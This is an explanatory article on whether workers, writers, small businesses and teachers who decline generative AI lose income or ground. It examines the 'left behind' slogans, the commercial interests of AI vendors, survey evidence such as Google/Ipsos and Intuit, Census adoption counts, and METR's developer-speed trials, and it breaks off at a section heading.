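# Do people who decline generative AI lose ground? The pressure on writers, small businesses, freelancers and teachers, and the evidence

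## The claim, and what would count as a penalty

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, code or other content on request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, writers, shop owners, office workers and teachers have been warned to use these tools or fall behind the people who do. Those who give the warning rarely say exactly what a person stands to lose, or by when, so the claim is hard to check.

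Writers usually hear the claim framed as a race. A romance novelist who goes by the name Coral Hart told the *New York Times* that she had produced more than 200 novels in a year with Claude. If another writer needs six months for a book, she asked, "who's going to win the race?" Landymore's *"Novelist" Boasts That Using AI She Can Churn Out a New Book* reports that the novels sold around 50,000 copies and earned six figures, and that Hart also runs a business teaching authors to write with AI. Aftermath's *No, AI Written Romance Novels Are Not Inevitable* calculates that this is about 250 copies a book. These figures show that AI made Hart fast, but not whether any slower writer sold less.

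For shop owners, the warning has reached the US Congress. On 20 January 2026, the House passed the AI for Main Street Act by 395 votes to 14 (Briceno, 2026, Fox News). The bill directs the government's small-business advice centres to help firms evaluate and adopt AI. Its sponsor, Mark Alford, said he wanted to make sure that entrepreneurs "aren't left behind" (Office of Rep. Mark Alford, *House Passes Alford's AI for Main Street Act*). In an earlier statement quoted by AfroTech, he said "Main Street is being left behind" while big businesses lead. Senator Maria Cantwell, who backed the Senate version, said AI was becoming "an essential workplace tool" (Office of Sen. Husted, 2026). In Britain, an opinion piece by Braund (2026), *Confidence is the new competitive advantage*, has a subheading warning that over a third of small and medium-sized firms "risk being permanently left behind".

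Employees mostly hear the slogan that AI will not take their job but someone who uses AI will. The teachers' version seems to be older than ChatGPT. GESS Education's *AI Won't Replace Teachers. But It Will Expose Complacency* credits the World Bank with a 2015 version about technology in general, and adds that educators who "stubbornly resist innovation" risk falling behind. According to a milder opinion article in Education Week (2025), not adapting carries "its own costs and consequences".

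### Four meanings of "left behind"

These statements run together at least four situations, and evidence for one of them is often no evidence at all for another.

The slogans mostly imply a non-user penalty: income, work or customers that a person loses because they do not use AI while comparable rivals do. To show such a penalty, a study has to take users and non-users who were alike before the tool arrived and compare what each group went on to earn or sell. Optimism about growth is a poor substitute for data on earnings or sales. *Small businesses that adopt AI are more optimistic about growth* (Hale, 2026) reports only the difference its title describes, but suggests that AI is "likely helping to unlock more revenue". A firm that is already growing has money to try new software and good reasons to be optimistic, so the gap in optimism could exist even if the software did nothing.

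A market-wide loss is a fall in demand or prices that AI causes for everyone in a line of work. If the going rate for product descriptions halves, it halves for copywriters who use AI and for those who don't, so comparing the two groups might show no gap. It helps instead to compare kinds of work that differ in exposure, meaning the share of an occupation's tasks that generative AI could speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them. *Generative AI impacts on intra-urban inequality and skill premium in Beijing* (2026) makes this comparison between neighbourhoods. It uses each area's exposure in 2018, four years before ChatGPT, and estimates that high exposure was associated with a later wage decline of about 13.1%. The figure doesn't show whether residents who took up AI did better than their neighbours, because it covers both users and non-users.

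Employers can also create a penalty by rule, for example by making AI use a condition of hiring or a criterion in annual reviews. A worker who declines AI can then lose out even if her work is as good and as quick as her colleague's. Evidence of this penalty would include the policy itself and cases where someone enforced it. Such a rule harms the worker it penalizes, but it doesn't establish that non-users produce less, and the employer can later drop it.

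Rules can also keep people from using AI. *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2024) surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations. Workers who thought ChatGPT could halve the time a task took, but who did not intend to use it, cited a need for training in 42% of cases and employer restrictions in 36%. Many of the people counted as non-users in any survey have therefore not chosen to decline AI.

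The last kind of penalty is a predicted loss, which has not happened yet. Braund's "permanently" is a prediction of this kind. Present-day data can't confirm it, so the most a reader can ask for is a mechanism, a date and some result that would count against it. Most versions of the warning include none of these.

### From using a tool to earning more

Even if the tool works, its user does not automatically earn more. Earnings rise only if using the tool saves time, the worker turns that time into more or better output, someone pays for the improvement, and the worker keeps some of the proceeds.

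The first measure to consider is time. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025) describes an experiment with over 6,000 workers on Microsoft's assistant for its office programs. Workers were most likely to use it to summarise meetings, but there was no corresponding fall in the time they spent in meetings. The researchers guess that better meetings attracted more work, such as extra brainstorming sessions.

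Saved time need not become output either. In the Danish survey, about 37% of workers said they would not do more of a task if ChatGPT saved them time on it, and only about 24% would give such tasks a larger share of their working day. (They may well have spent the spare hour on something pleasant or useful. It just doesn't show up as more of the thing they sell.)

Rivals' use of AI can affect a worker by changing the price of the work. DiNardo and Pischke set out the logic for computers in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, a 1996 working paper published as a journal article in 1997. In a competitive labour market, nobody can earn a private return on a tool that everybody else can also use, and the return goes to people with a scarce skill. Chatbot subscriptions are widely available, so one would expect much of the gain to go to clients, who learn that the job now takes less time and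 offer less for it. Workers may then be in an adoption bind, where each takes up AI for protection while its spread pushes down the price of their work.

Who keeps the remaining gain depends on how the worker is paid. If a translator who charges by the hour finishes a job in three hours instead of five, she bills for three, and the client pays less. A salaried employee who drafts twice as many letters earns the same until someone renegotiates the salary, so until then the employer benefits from the extra work.

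Non-users can lose ground even if users gain nothing. If clients take the whole gain through lower prices, the user is no richer than before, but the non-user has to match the lower price while still working all five hours.

### Computers, pencils and pay

People argued about whether new tools benefit their users long before ChatGPT. DiNardo and Pischke open their paper with a 1983 remark by Joseph Engelberger, founder of the robot maker Unimation, that a factory owner without a computer-aided design and manufacturing system would soon be too embarrassed to show his face at the country club. By the early 1990s economists had data to argue about, and the central problem turned out to be selection. People who take up a tool tend to differ beforehand from those who do not, which can produce a gap between the two groups that the tool did not cause.

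Krueger (1993), in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*, estimated that American workers who used a computer on the job earned 10 to 15% more than otherwise similar workers. His 1991 working paper reports that the share of workers using a computer rose from 24.6% in 1984 to 37.4% in 1989, and that the raw gap in hourly pay in 1989 was 38.4%. The gap fell to 20.6% when he adjusted for education, experience, sex, union membership and similar traits, to 13.9% when he also compared people within the same occupational groups, and to 11.4% when he adjusted for industry as well.

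The gap shrinks by more than two thirds when the people being compared are more alike, and it might well shrink further if one could measure more about them. Krueger described the analysis as nonexperimental and his causal reading as tentative, and he looked for ways to test it. If computer use merely marked out able people, those who used a computer at home should have earned a similar premium. But people who used one only at home earned about 7% more than people who used none, while those who used one only at work earned roughly 17.7% more. He also had callers telephone temporary-employment agencies in four cities. On average, the agencies quoted $12.77 an hour for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without.

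DiNardo and Pischke responded to Krueger using three German surveys, from 1979 to 1992, each of which asked slightly under 30,000 workers about many kinds of tools. Using Krueger's techniques, they found a computer gap much like the American one, about 11 to 17% depending on the year. They then ran the same calculation for other tools and for sitting at work. Workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11 to 13% more than those who did not. The gap was 12 to 14% for telephones and 9 to 13% for calculators, and workers who sat down to do their jobs earned about 10% more. Those who used hand tools such as hammers and screwdrivers earned about 10% less.

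It is hard to believe that pencils raised anyone's productivity by an eighth. People who use pencils at work tend to have office jobs and the traits that get people those jobs. Even within narrowly defined occupations, users of the various office tools earned 4 to 7% more. DiNardo and Pischke imagine a research assistant who mistakenly uses the pencil variable instead of the computer one, and doubt that the economist could tell from the wage results. They do not rule out that some of the wage gap for computer users was a real return to using computers, but this kind of comparison could not establish that.

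One way to test for a penalty is to compare the same people before and after they start using a technology. *New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) did this with French data that followed workers and their firms over time. Computer users earned 15 to 20% more than non-users, but they had most of that lead before they started using computers. Computer use itself raised wages by 2%. Wage data alone would not show that computer users were also less likely to lose their jobs, as long as bad business conditions did not last too long. This held after the economists corrected for selection.

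Selection also affects comparisons between people who use AI and people who don't. Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to Danish registers and found that, within the same occupation, workers who had used ChatGPT for work already earned slightly more before it existed. They were also younger, and women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it. A simple comparison of today's pay would credit ChatGPT with part of a pay gap that predates it. But if freelancers turn to AI because they are losing work, the comparison could make AI's effect on their earnings look worse than it is.

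### Two ways to deal with selection

An invented example shows how researchers try to get around this. Every figure in it is made up. Take 200 freelance copywriters, half of whom take up AI during the year, and a group of electricians, whose work AI barely touches. Their average monthly incomes are:

| Group | Before | A year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copywriters who take up AI | £3,000 | £2,900 | −£100 |
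| Copywriters who do not | £2,500 | £2,300 | −£200 |
| Electricians | £2,600 | £2,650 | +£50 |

A survey at the end of the year would find the AI users £600 a month ahead, but £500 of that gap existed at the start. Difference-in-differences compares the changes instead of the levels, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. Users lost £100 and non-users lost £200, so the estimated non-user penalty is £100 a month.

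If copywriters' incomes would otherwise have risen by £50, as the electricians' did, then users are £150 short of where they would have been and non-users are £250 short. Both groups share a market-wide loss of £150, which is larger than the £100 penalty for not using AI. A study of copywriters alone would miss this shared loss, because it cancels out when users are compared with non-users.

All this assumes what economists call parallel trends, meaning that without AI the groups would have changed by the same amount. The Beijing study makes this assumption explicitly for its neighbourhoods and checks it against their wage histories. The assumption could easily fail among the copywriters. Perhaps those who took up AI already had growing client lists, in which case some of the £100 has nothing to do with the software.

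A randomised trial avoids the problem by choosing at random who gets a tool or advice. Suppose a lottery gives 100 of the 200 copywriters an AI subscription. Both groups then include keen and reluctant writers, and both start with an average of around £2,750. If a year later those with the subscription average £2,620 and those without it £2,580, the tool was worth about £40 a month, allowing for chance differences, and the other £60 in the earlier estimate came from selection that the estimate had not removed. Humlum and Vestergaard ran a trial of advice within their survey, telling a random part of the sample how much time experts thought ChatGPT could save. Those workers changed their beliefs, but they used ChatGPT no more over the following two weeks.

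Trials also have limits. They usually assign access at random, and people then choose whether to use the tool. The Copilot experiment's basic estimate covers everyone with access, including workers who did not use the tool regularly. Most workers in the study could also use ChatGPT or something similar, so the comparison group was not made up of people who went without AI. A trial with 100 subscriptions is also too small to change the market price of copywriting. It can measure how the tool affects a few writers while most of their rivals lack it, but the warning is about a market in which nearly everyone has it.

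## AI companies and their investors: what they say about non-users and what they gain

Long before companies sold chatbots, people were warning workers that colleagues with better tools would replace them. It is unclear who did so first, but an early candidate is Ray Clifford of the Defense Language Institute, which teaches languages to the US military. By 2008 he had said that computers would not replace teachers, but "teachers who use computers will replace teachers who don't". The *Introduction* (2016) to *The Routledge Handbook of Language Learning and Technology* quotes the line from a work published in 2008. A World Bank blog post makes the same claim about teachers and technology, and is probably the source of the 2015 version that GESS Education credits to the bank.

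The economists Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2017) applied the idea to AI in *The Business of Artificial Intelligence*, a *Harvard Business Review* article. They ended by predicting that over the next decade "managers who use AI will replace those who don't". Unusually, they set a deadline, which falls in 2027. They were writing five years before ChatGPT and had in mind machine learning of the kind that sorts invoices or spots cancer cells. The Indian School of Business used the prediction as a headline in ISBInsight's *Managers Who Use AI Will Replace Those Who Don't* (2018).

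Radiologists have their own version of the saying, usually credited to Curtis Langlotz of Stanford. According to the *Summary of the proceedings of the International Forum 2021*, S. Liu of the Chinese Society of Radiology quoted it and said it was coming true in China. Liu also reported that more Chinese radiologists were using AI every year, but this doesn't show that those who don't use it have lost jobs to colleagues who do.

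Three people then used the slogan in May 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT came out. The World Economic Forum (2023) quotes the economist Richard Baldwin telling its Growth Summit that "it's someone using AI who will take your job". On 10 May, Fortune (2023) published a version about managers from Rob Thomas of IBM. On 27 May (the date given by Taiwan News), Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang told graduates in Taipei that while some people feared AI would take their jobs, "someone who's expert with AI will". TechCentral also quotes him as saying that agile companies would benefit and "companies less so will perish".

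Later speakers have both softened and hardened it. In July 2024 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that "maybe" people who use AI will replace people who don't, as quoted in Slashdot's *AI Won't Replace Human Workers, But People Who Use It Will*. In October 2026, Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky put employees who resist AI among the workers who "will not survive", according to IBTimes UK's *Airbnb CEO Brian Chesky Warns 2 Types of Workers 'Will Not Survive'* (2026). (The others were managers who only supervise.)

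Some of these people had an obvious commercial interest, since IBM sells AI software and Nvidia sells the chips that AI runs on. But Clifford worked for a military language school and Baldwin for a graduate institute in Geneva, neither of which sells AI. Airbnb mainly buys AI, but as an employer Chesky could make his own forecast come true by dismissing the people it describes, which would be a penalty by rule.

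Baldwin did explain how non-users could fall behind. *It's not AI that is going to take your job*, by Mok, reports his example of a nurse who becomes much more capable with a medical AI tool, and his view that AI gives more power to "especially those average workers". If he is right, a nurse without the tool falls behind her colleagues. But if average workers catch up with good ones, the good ones also become easier to replace, and DiNardo and Pischke's point about scarce skills applies. The slogan implies that workers who use AI will keep their jobs, but it doesn't address what those jobs will then pay.

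### What the sellers need

The most detailed figures on the financial interest come from Anthropic, the maker of Claude, which has filed to sell shares to the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the company disclosed $895.4 billion in commitments to buy or lease, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and third-quarter revenue of $16.96 billion. At that quarter's rate, the commitments equal about thirteen years of revenue. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated computing payments.

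Anthropic's US$895.4 billion in AI commitments puts less immediate pressure on the company than the total suggests. The commitments run through 2045, and Anthropic expects most of the longer-term ones to come due after 2030. It can also get out of some of them. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) notes that $213.8 billion depends on contractual conditions or carries termination rights.

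Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in contractual payments in the year after 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). Four quarters at the third quarter's level would bring in $67.8 billion. To cover these payments, before it pays any salaries, the company has to keep growing or raise the difference from investors, who will also want to see growth. People who decide they can do without AI make that growth harder to achieve.

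Anthropic may not depend on florists and freelance copywriters. PitchBook (2026), a firm that supplies data to investors, put enterprise customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue in June 2026 and counted more than 1,000 customers with contracts worth over $1 million a year. A $1 million contract brings in about as much as 4,000 subscriptions at $20 a month. PitchBook also estimated that existing customers were spending 40% more than a year before, and called that estimate conservative. According to Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the danger for Anthropic is that businesses rebel against the cost.

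Other people in the industry do look to small firms for growth. Jha (2026) makes the case in his title, *Why the future of AI depends on SMB adoption* (SMB means small and medium-sized business). This roughly reverses the usual warning, since it implies that AI sellers need small businesses.

AI companies have a commercial interest in warning people who don't use AI, but the warning may still be right. The companies see how customers use their products in far more detail than outside researchers can, so they could well be the first to notice a real penalty for non-users. Their commercial interest explains why they warn so forcefully, and it is a reason to expect them to publish flattering findings and withhold dull ones. It doesn't show whether non-users lose income or work, so it makes sense to check what the companies' evidence compares and whether it includes non-users.

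### The survey behind "4.5 times"

In February 2026, Google published one of the most quoted pieces of such evidence, Google and Ipsos' *The Path to AI Fluency* (2026). The report uses a December 2025 poll by the research firm Ipsos. The sample was good, with 4,464 employed American adults from a panel recruited to represent the whole population. Of these, 60% did not use AI at work, 35% were what the report calls "AI Explorers", and 5% were "AI Fluent".

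Workers counted as fluent if they had redesigned or reorganised significant portions of their work using AI, or if they had made smaller adjustments but used AI at least weekly for eight or more kinds of task, such as writing, learning or data analysis. Explorers used it for fewer than eight kinds of task, typically now and then. "Fluent" here refers to how much people said they did with AI, because nobody tested how well they used it.

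Ipsos then asked the users whether, in their opinion, using AI had resulted in various achievements at work.

| Reported result of using AI | AI Fluent (215 people) | AI Explorers (1,588 people) | Non-users (2,661 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher wages or compensation benefits | 18% | 4% | Not asked |
| A promotion | 12% | 3% | Not asked |
| Better job security | 26% | 7% | Not asked |
| Any achievement listed | 60% | 17% | Not asked |
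| Hours saved per week (median guess) | 8 | 3 | Not asked |

The famous multiple is 18% divided by 4%. It compares heavy users with light users and leaves out non-users, who cannot say whether AI got them a raise. To find a non-user penalty, Ipsos would have had to ask all three groups whether their pay had gone up or, better, check their payslips. The survey does not rule out that non-users got raises just as often, for other reasons.

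Even the comparison between users has a selection problem, and the definition makes it worse. An employee who can reorganise a significant portion of her own work probably has some seniority, and she may have been promoted before she had that freedom. Google itself reported in a July 2026 study that AI use at work correlates strongly with higher wages and education. People in well-paid jobs may both use AI more and be more likely to get raises.

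The findings also rely on self-report. Respondents had to work out why they got a raise, which even their managers might struggle to do, and enthusiasts may give AI too much credit. The hours saved are guesses too (the question begins "If you had to guess"). The report gives a figure of eight hours a week, which would come to nearly 400 a year, yet one of its headlines is about "an extra 50+ hours of productivity per year".

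Chance is a lesser concern. The 18% comes from 215 people and could be off by about five points either way, which still leaves a clear gap. If every answer is taken at face value, 18% of the fluent 5% and 4% of the exploring 35% got higher pay because of AI, or about 2.3% of American employees. More than four in five fluent employees reported no such gain.

Later coverage made the figure sound more alarming. Fortune's *Google report warns that only 5% of workers are AI fluent* (2026) correctly described the comparison group as workers in the early stages of using AI, but its headline said that workers were "likely losing raises and promotions as a result". A website about AI skills went further with *Only 5% of Workers Are AI Fluent. They Earn 4.5x More*, which would mean that if the comparison group earned $50,000 a year, fluent workers would earn $225,000.

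Ipsos says it did the research for Grow with Google, Google's training programme, which needed "insights it could act on". The report recommends that employers provide AI tools and training, and Google launched an eight-hour AI Professional Certificate alongside it. Google's chief economist, Fabien Curto Millet, told Fortune that employers who fail to invest in training risk "losing ground to competitors who are already reaping these rewards". Google's interest in the results doesn't make the poll dishonest. The report includes the poll's questions and sample sizes, so readers can see that the claim about lost raises doesn't follow.

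The poll's better evidence of a penalty for declining AI comes from a separate sample of 1,511 hiring managers, 70% of whom said they require or prefer AI skills when hiring. That figure includes managers with only a "slight preference", excludes organisations with fewer than 100 employees, and is based on what managers said rather than whom they hired. Still, it gives applicants who decline AI reason for concern.

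Other vendors publish similar figures. For example, Intuit runs a QuickBooks survey of small businesses, and the freelance marketplace Upwork reports a figure on AI freelancers' pay.

### Advertising to small firms

AI companies do some of their selling to small businesses through training. Google's *A people-first skills pilot, exploring AI adoption in the workplace* (2025) describes hands-on AI lessons for small and medium-sized businesses in Britain, with parallel pilots for union members and educators. AI companies also fund training for educators elsewhere. Such courses may be useful, but they also introduce businesses to the product, and the seller learns what holds buyers back.

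Ordinary advertising tends to show people succeeding with a product. For the Super Bowl in February 2025, Google made commercials featuring a small business from each of the 50 US states, with the owners using Gemini. Such advertisements can show what the tool does, but not how a user's sales compare with those of a similar business that never bought it.

Some disreputable sellers promise buyers an income. In August 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive marketing, sued Air AI, which sold business coaching and software that it said could handle sales and customer-service calls in place of human staff. The Commission alleged that the company had deceived entrepreneurs and small-business owners with claims about business growth, likely earnings and refund guarantees. A suit over one seller's promises is little evidence of whether AI helps small firms in general, but it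 does show that owners who worry about being left behind also risk losing money by adopting the wrong product in a hurry.

A promise of earnings also gives a regulator something to check, which the slogan about losing your job to an AI user does not.

### Do the warnings work?

It is much less clear that any of this gets people to use AI, because the evidence is thin and mostly indirect.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Most of you are rejecting AI*, told *Fortune* readers in April that the data showed they were "running out of time". His main source was a survey of 3,750 executives and employees in 14 countries by WalkMe, which sells software that guides employees through other software. In the previous 30 days, 54% had bypassed their company's AI tools and done the work by hand, and another 33% had not used AI at all. Lichtenberg counts both groups as avoiding or rejecting AI, though someone in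 the first group may have bypassed a tool once and used it willingly for the rest of the month.

To show what the holdouts are losing, he compares two figures. Goldman Sachs economists found that AI saves people who use it correctly 40 to 60 minutes a day, and WalkMe estimates that workers lose 51 working days a year to technology friction. He calls this "nearly symmetrical", but over 230 working days, 40 to 60 minutes a day adds up to 19 to 29 eight-hour days, roughly half of 51. More importantly, friction takes time from people who try to use technology and can't get it to work, so an employee who never opens the AI tool avoids the friction it causes.

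Warnings may not be very effective, since some people who believe them still don't use AI at work. In the Google and Ipsos poll, 42% of non-users agreed that AI use is inevitable and that workers must adapt to stay relevant. Asked what stopped them, 53% of non-users said AI wasn't relevant to their job. The poll recorded their answers at a single point in time, so some may have started using AI since.

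The Danish trial described earlier is closer to a proper test. In that trial, telling workers about ChatGPT's time savings did not make them use it more. But the message described a benefit rather than a threat, and two weeks is a short time, so a frightening message repeated for three years could have a larger effect. Settling the question would require a similar trial of frightening messages.

Access may matter more than persuasion. In the American poll, employees whose organisations gave them AI tools and guidance were 2.5 times as likely to use AI as other employees. Some of that gap is surely also due to selection, since employers have more reason to buy AI tools for staff whose work suits them.

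## Small-business AI use in the US Census count and in the QuickBooks survey

About a quarter of American employers told the US Census Bureau in autumn 2026 that they had used AI in the previous two weeks. According to Intuit QuickBooks' *2026 AI Impact Report* (2026), 77% of American small and midsize firms were using it at least monthly in January 2026. Intuit sells AI tools itself. A shop owner who doesn't use AI would be in the majority by the Census count but in a small minority by Intuit's. Among American firms in Intuit's survey that used AI, 43% said it had raised their revenue and 2% said it had lowered it.

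### The official count

The U.S. Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, drawing on a sample of 1.2 million. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) covers the surveys from December 2025 to May 2026, when between 17% and 20% of firms were using AI. The rate was 37% among firms with 250 or more employees and under 20% among those with four or fewer. Use grew among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. Rates also varied by industry, with about 40% of firms using AI in the information sector and 14% in retail.

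Later surveys showed small firms adopting AI too. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's running table of the Census Bureau's results, lists the national rate of AI use as 17.3% in mid-November 2025 and 25.0% a year later. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*, Willison (2026) averaged the six surveys up to early October 2026 by firm size and found a rate of 40.7% for firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% for those with one to four.

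Firms with one to four employees were slightly more likely to use AI than those with five to 19, of which 21% to 22% did. Willison's chart has no margins of error, so the difference could be due to chance. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) also found a J-shaped pattern in the bureau's data. One possible reason is that many very small firms are very young, and young firms tend to use AI more.

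The Census count covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out most freelancers and independent writers. The response rate was also low, at around 10% during the winter of 2025–26, when the bureau added extra questions about AI. That still came to about 117,000 businesses, but the percentages will be off if keen users of AI are more or less willing than others to fill in government forms.

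### Why other counts are so different

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares the bureau's figure with two others from the end of 2025, one from a survey of individual workers and one from a survey of senior executives. The table adds Intuit's two counts and the bureau's figure weighted by number of staff.

| Source | What it counts | Period | Share |
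|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Employers that used AI in the past two weeks | December 2025 | 18% |
| Census Bureau, weighted by staff | The same, with each firm counted by its number of employees | November 2025 to January 2026 | 32% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Share of the workforce at firms whose executives report AI use | November 2025 | 78% |
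| Intuit QuickBooks, survey | Firms with up to 100 employees that use any AI tool at least monthly | January 2026 | 77% |
| Intuit QuickBooks, payments | QuickBooks firms that ever paid for a dedicated AI tool | 2021 to 2025 | 12% |

The wording of the question makes a large difference. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). When the bureau asked instead about "any of its business functions", the share jumped to about 18%. A bakery that used ChatGPT only for its newsletter could truthfully have answered no in October and yes in December.

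European firms answer both kinds of question, and Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, found that five times as many used AI for any business purpose as used it for production. They suspect that even the new American question misses some use. (The wording changed again on 19 October 2026, when an executive order led the bureau to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI. The national rate barely moved.)

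Weighting by employment matters because the 0.9% of US firms with at least 250 employees account for 56% of employment. In a group of nine firms with four employees each and one with 64, if only the largest uses AI, then 10% of the firms use it, but 64% of the employees work at a firm that does. An owner who wants to know how many of her competitors use AI needs the unweighted figure, preferably for her own trade.

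The estimates also depend on who answers the survey. Allen attributes most of the variation in the estimates to what each survey counts and whom it samples, but notes that senior executives may now feel some pressure to report that their firms use AI. About one in ten of the Census Bureau's respondents did not know whether their business used it.

Payment records avoid these problems, but the results depend heavily on which businesses are counted. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* gives a rate of 46.6% from business spending. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) puts the share of businesses paying for AI at more than half by September 2026. Ramp sells company cards and expense software, and its customers probably adopt new software more readily than the average QuickBooks customer. Payment records also miss businesses that use only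 free chatbots, which probably explains much of the gap between Intuit's 77% and its 12%.

### What firms use AI for, and why others don't

A business can count as an AI user even if it uses AI only a little. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 57% of the firms that used AI had it in three or fewer of the 15 business functions the Census Bureau asked about. The most common functions were sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Among firms whose employees used generative AI, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, so a typical adopter may well be a firm where someone uses a chatbot to draft advertisements.

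The bureau also asked firms that did not plan to use AI why not. In North Carolina, where AI use closely tracks the national average, the most common answer was that it was "not applicable" to the business, and the second was not knowing what AI could do. The NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence* concludes that these reasons matter more than cost or technical readiness. The two answers probably overlap, since an owner who doesn't know what AI can do can't easily judge whether it applies to her business, though she may be right that it doesn't. Most non-users in Google's poll of employees likewise said that AI wasn't relevant to their work.

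In Intuit's survey, by contrast, the leading concerns among American firms were privacy and security (36%), lack of knowledge about AI (28%) and possible bias or errors (26%). Intuit asked all respondents what had kept them from using AI or from "making more use of it", and about three quarters of them were already using it, so the answers are mostly users' concerns. Star-Telegram's *Small businesses using AI are 20 times more likely to report revenue*, which QuickBooks wrote, nevertheless presents them as the obstacles for businesses that "haven't adopted AI yet".

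### Forty-three to two

The revenue figures come from the same quarterly survey. In January 2026 Intuit surveyed 2,222 American business owners and senior executives. Some came from a commercial survey panel and others were Intuit customers, and all were compensated. Intuit asked those who used AI whether it had increased revenue, decreased it or made no change. They could also answer "don't know" or "not applicable". The published figures leave out those last two responses, which made up 55% of the answers, so most users did not credit AI with any extra revenue.

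The Star-Telegram based its headline claim, "20 times more likely to report revenue gains", on the 43% of AI users who reported gains and the 2% who reported losses. A hurried reader could easily think the comparison is with firms that don't use AI. The article encourages that reading by stating that AI users "outperform nonusers across every market". But Intuit put the question only to AI users, as Google and Ipsos did in their poll of employees.

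Three invented towns show what is missing. Each has 100 cafés that use AI and 100 that don't.

| Town | Users who say AI raised revenue | Users who say AI lowered it | Average sales growth, users | Average sales growth, non-users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby | 43 | 2 | 3% | 1% |
| Birchwood | 43 | 2 | 3% | 3% |
| Coldharbour | 43 | 2 | 3% | 5% |

A survey of AI users would find the same 43-to-2 ratio in all three places, even though non-users are losing ground in Ashby, keeping pace in Birchwood and pulling ahead in Coldharbour. The owners' answers could be accurate everywhere. In Coldharbour, AI may have brought 43 cafés some extra business while the non-users gained more by spending their time and money on better coffee. The ratio also does not show how much each café gained or lost. If 43 cafés gain £100 each and two lose £5,000 each, the group is £5,700 worse off.

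Even in Ashby, the gap might come from differences in which firms choose to use AI. Intuit found that 38% of American firms aiming for fast growth paid for AI, compared with 16% of those aiming for stability.

The Census Bureau asked AI-using firms a question about staff numbers very similar to Intuit's, which allows a rough check on how typical Intuit's respondents are. In the winter of 2025–26, as Tabarrok reports, 2.3% of these firms said AI had increased their employment, 2.0% said it had decreased it and 95.7% reported no change. In Intuit's January survey, 17% of American users reported an increase and 4% a decrease. The bureau asked only about the previous six months and Intuit set no time limit, which could explain part of the difference but is unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap in reported increases. Intuit's paid respondents are probably keener on AI than most owners, and if so,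 they would also be quicker to credit it with revenue. Goldman Sachs' *Ninety-three percent report positive business impact, yet only 14% have fully integrated* gives similarly positive figures, from a survey of owners conducted through the bank's own small-business programme.

Intuit could have run a much better test of AI's effect on revenue. It holds at least 12 months of complete revenue records for each of 5.3 million businesses and knows which of them paid for AI, which is enough for a very large difference-in-differences study. The report instead uses these records to describe who pays for AI, and relies on owners' opinions for the effect on revenue.

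### Developers who felt faster

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, has shown that people can be wrong about whether AI saves them time. In the first half of 2025, it asked experienced programmers to list tasks on open-source projects they already worked on, then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39% longer. Yet Bowley (2026) points out in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

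These people were judging their own work, on tasks with a clear beginning and end. An owner who says AI raised revenue has to estimate what sales would have been without it, which is harder.

The finding that AI slowed programmers down is now out of date. METR (2026) started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. The returning developers finished tasks about 18% faster with AI, with a margin of error from 38% faster to 9% slower. The new developers were an estimated 4% faster, with a margin from 15% faster to 9% slower. Bowley warns against posts that present this as proof of an 18% boost. Both ranges include zero effect, and METR describes the data as unreliable.

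Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. One developer finished none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged participation too. The missing people and tasks were probably the ones where AI saved the most time, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger than its estimates.

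Later evidence points the same way, but the size of the effect is still uncertain. Epoch AI, a research group, examined the code that engineers contributed to OpenAI's Codex project. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. However, AI models made those time estimates, and an AI company's own engineers are not typical developers. In a May 2026 survey, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of added value of any group, which METR suspects is because they had in mind the earlier gap between perception and measurement.

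As of late 2026, AI probably makes experienced programmers faster, but programmers who correctly report a speedup can still badly misjudge its size. Self-reports are sometimes more reliable. When Bick and colleagues asked workers in seven countries how much time AI had saved them in the past week, the answers broadly matched the results of experiments. But hours saved are easier to estimate than revenue.

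### Do firms that use AI perform better?

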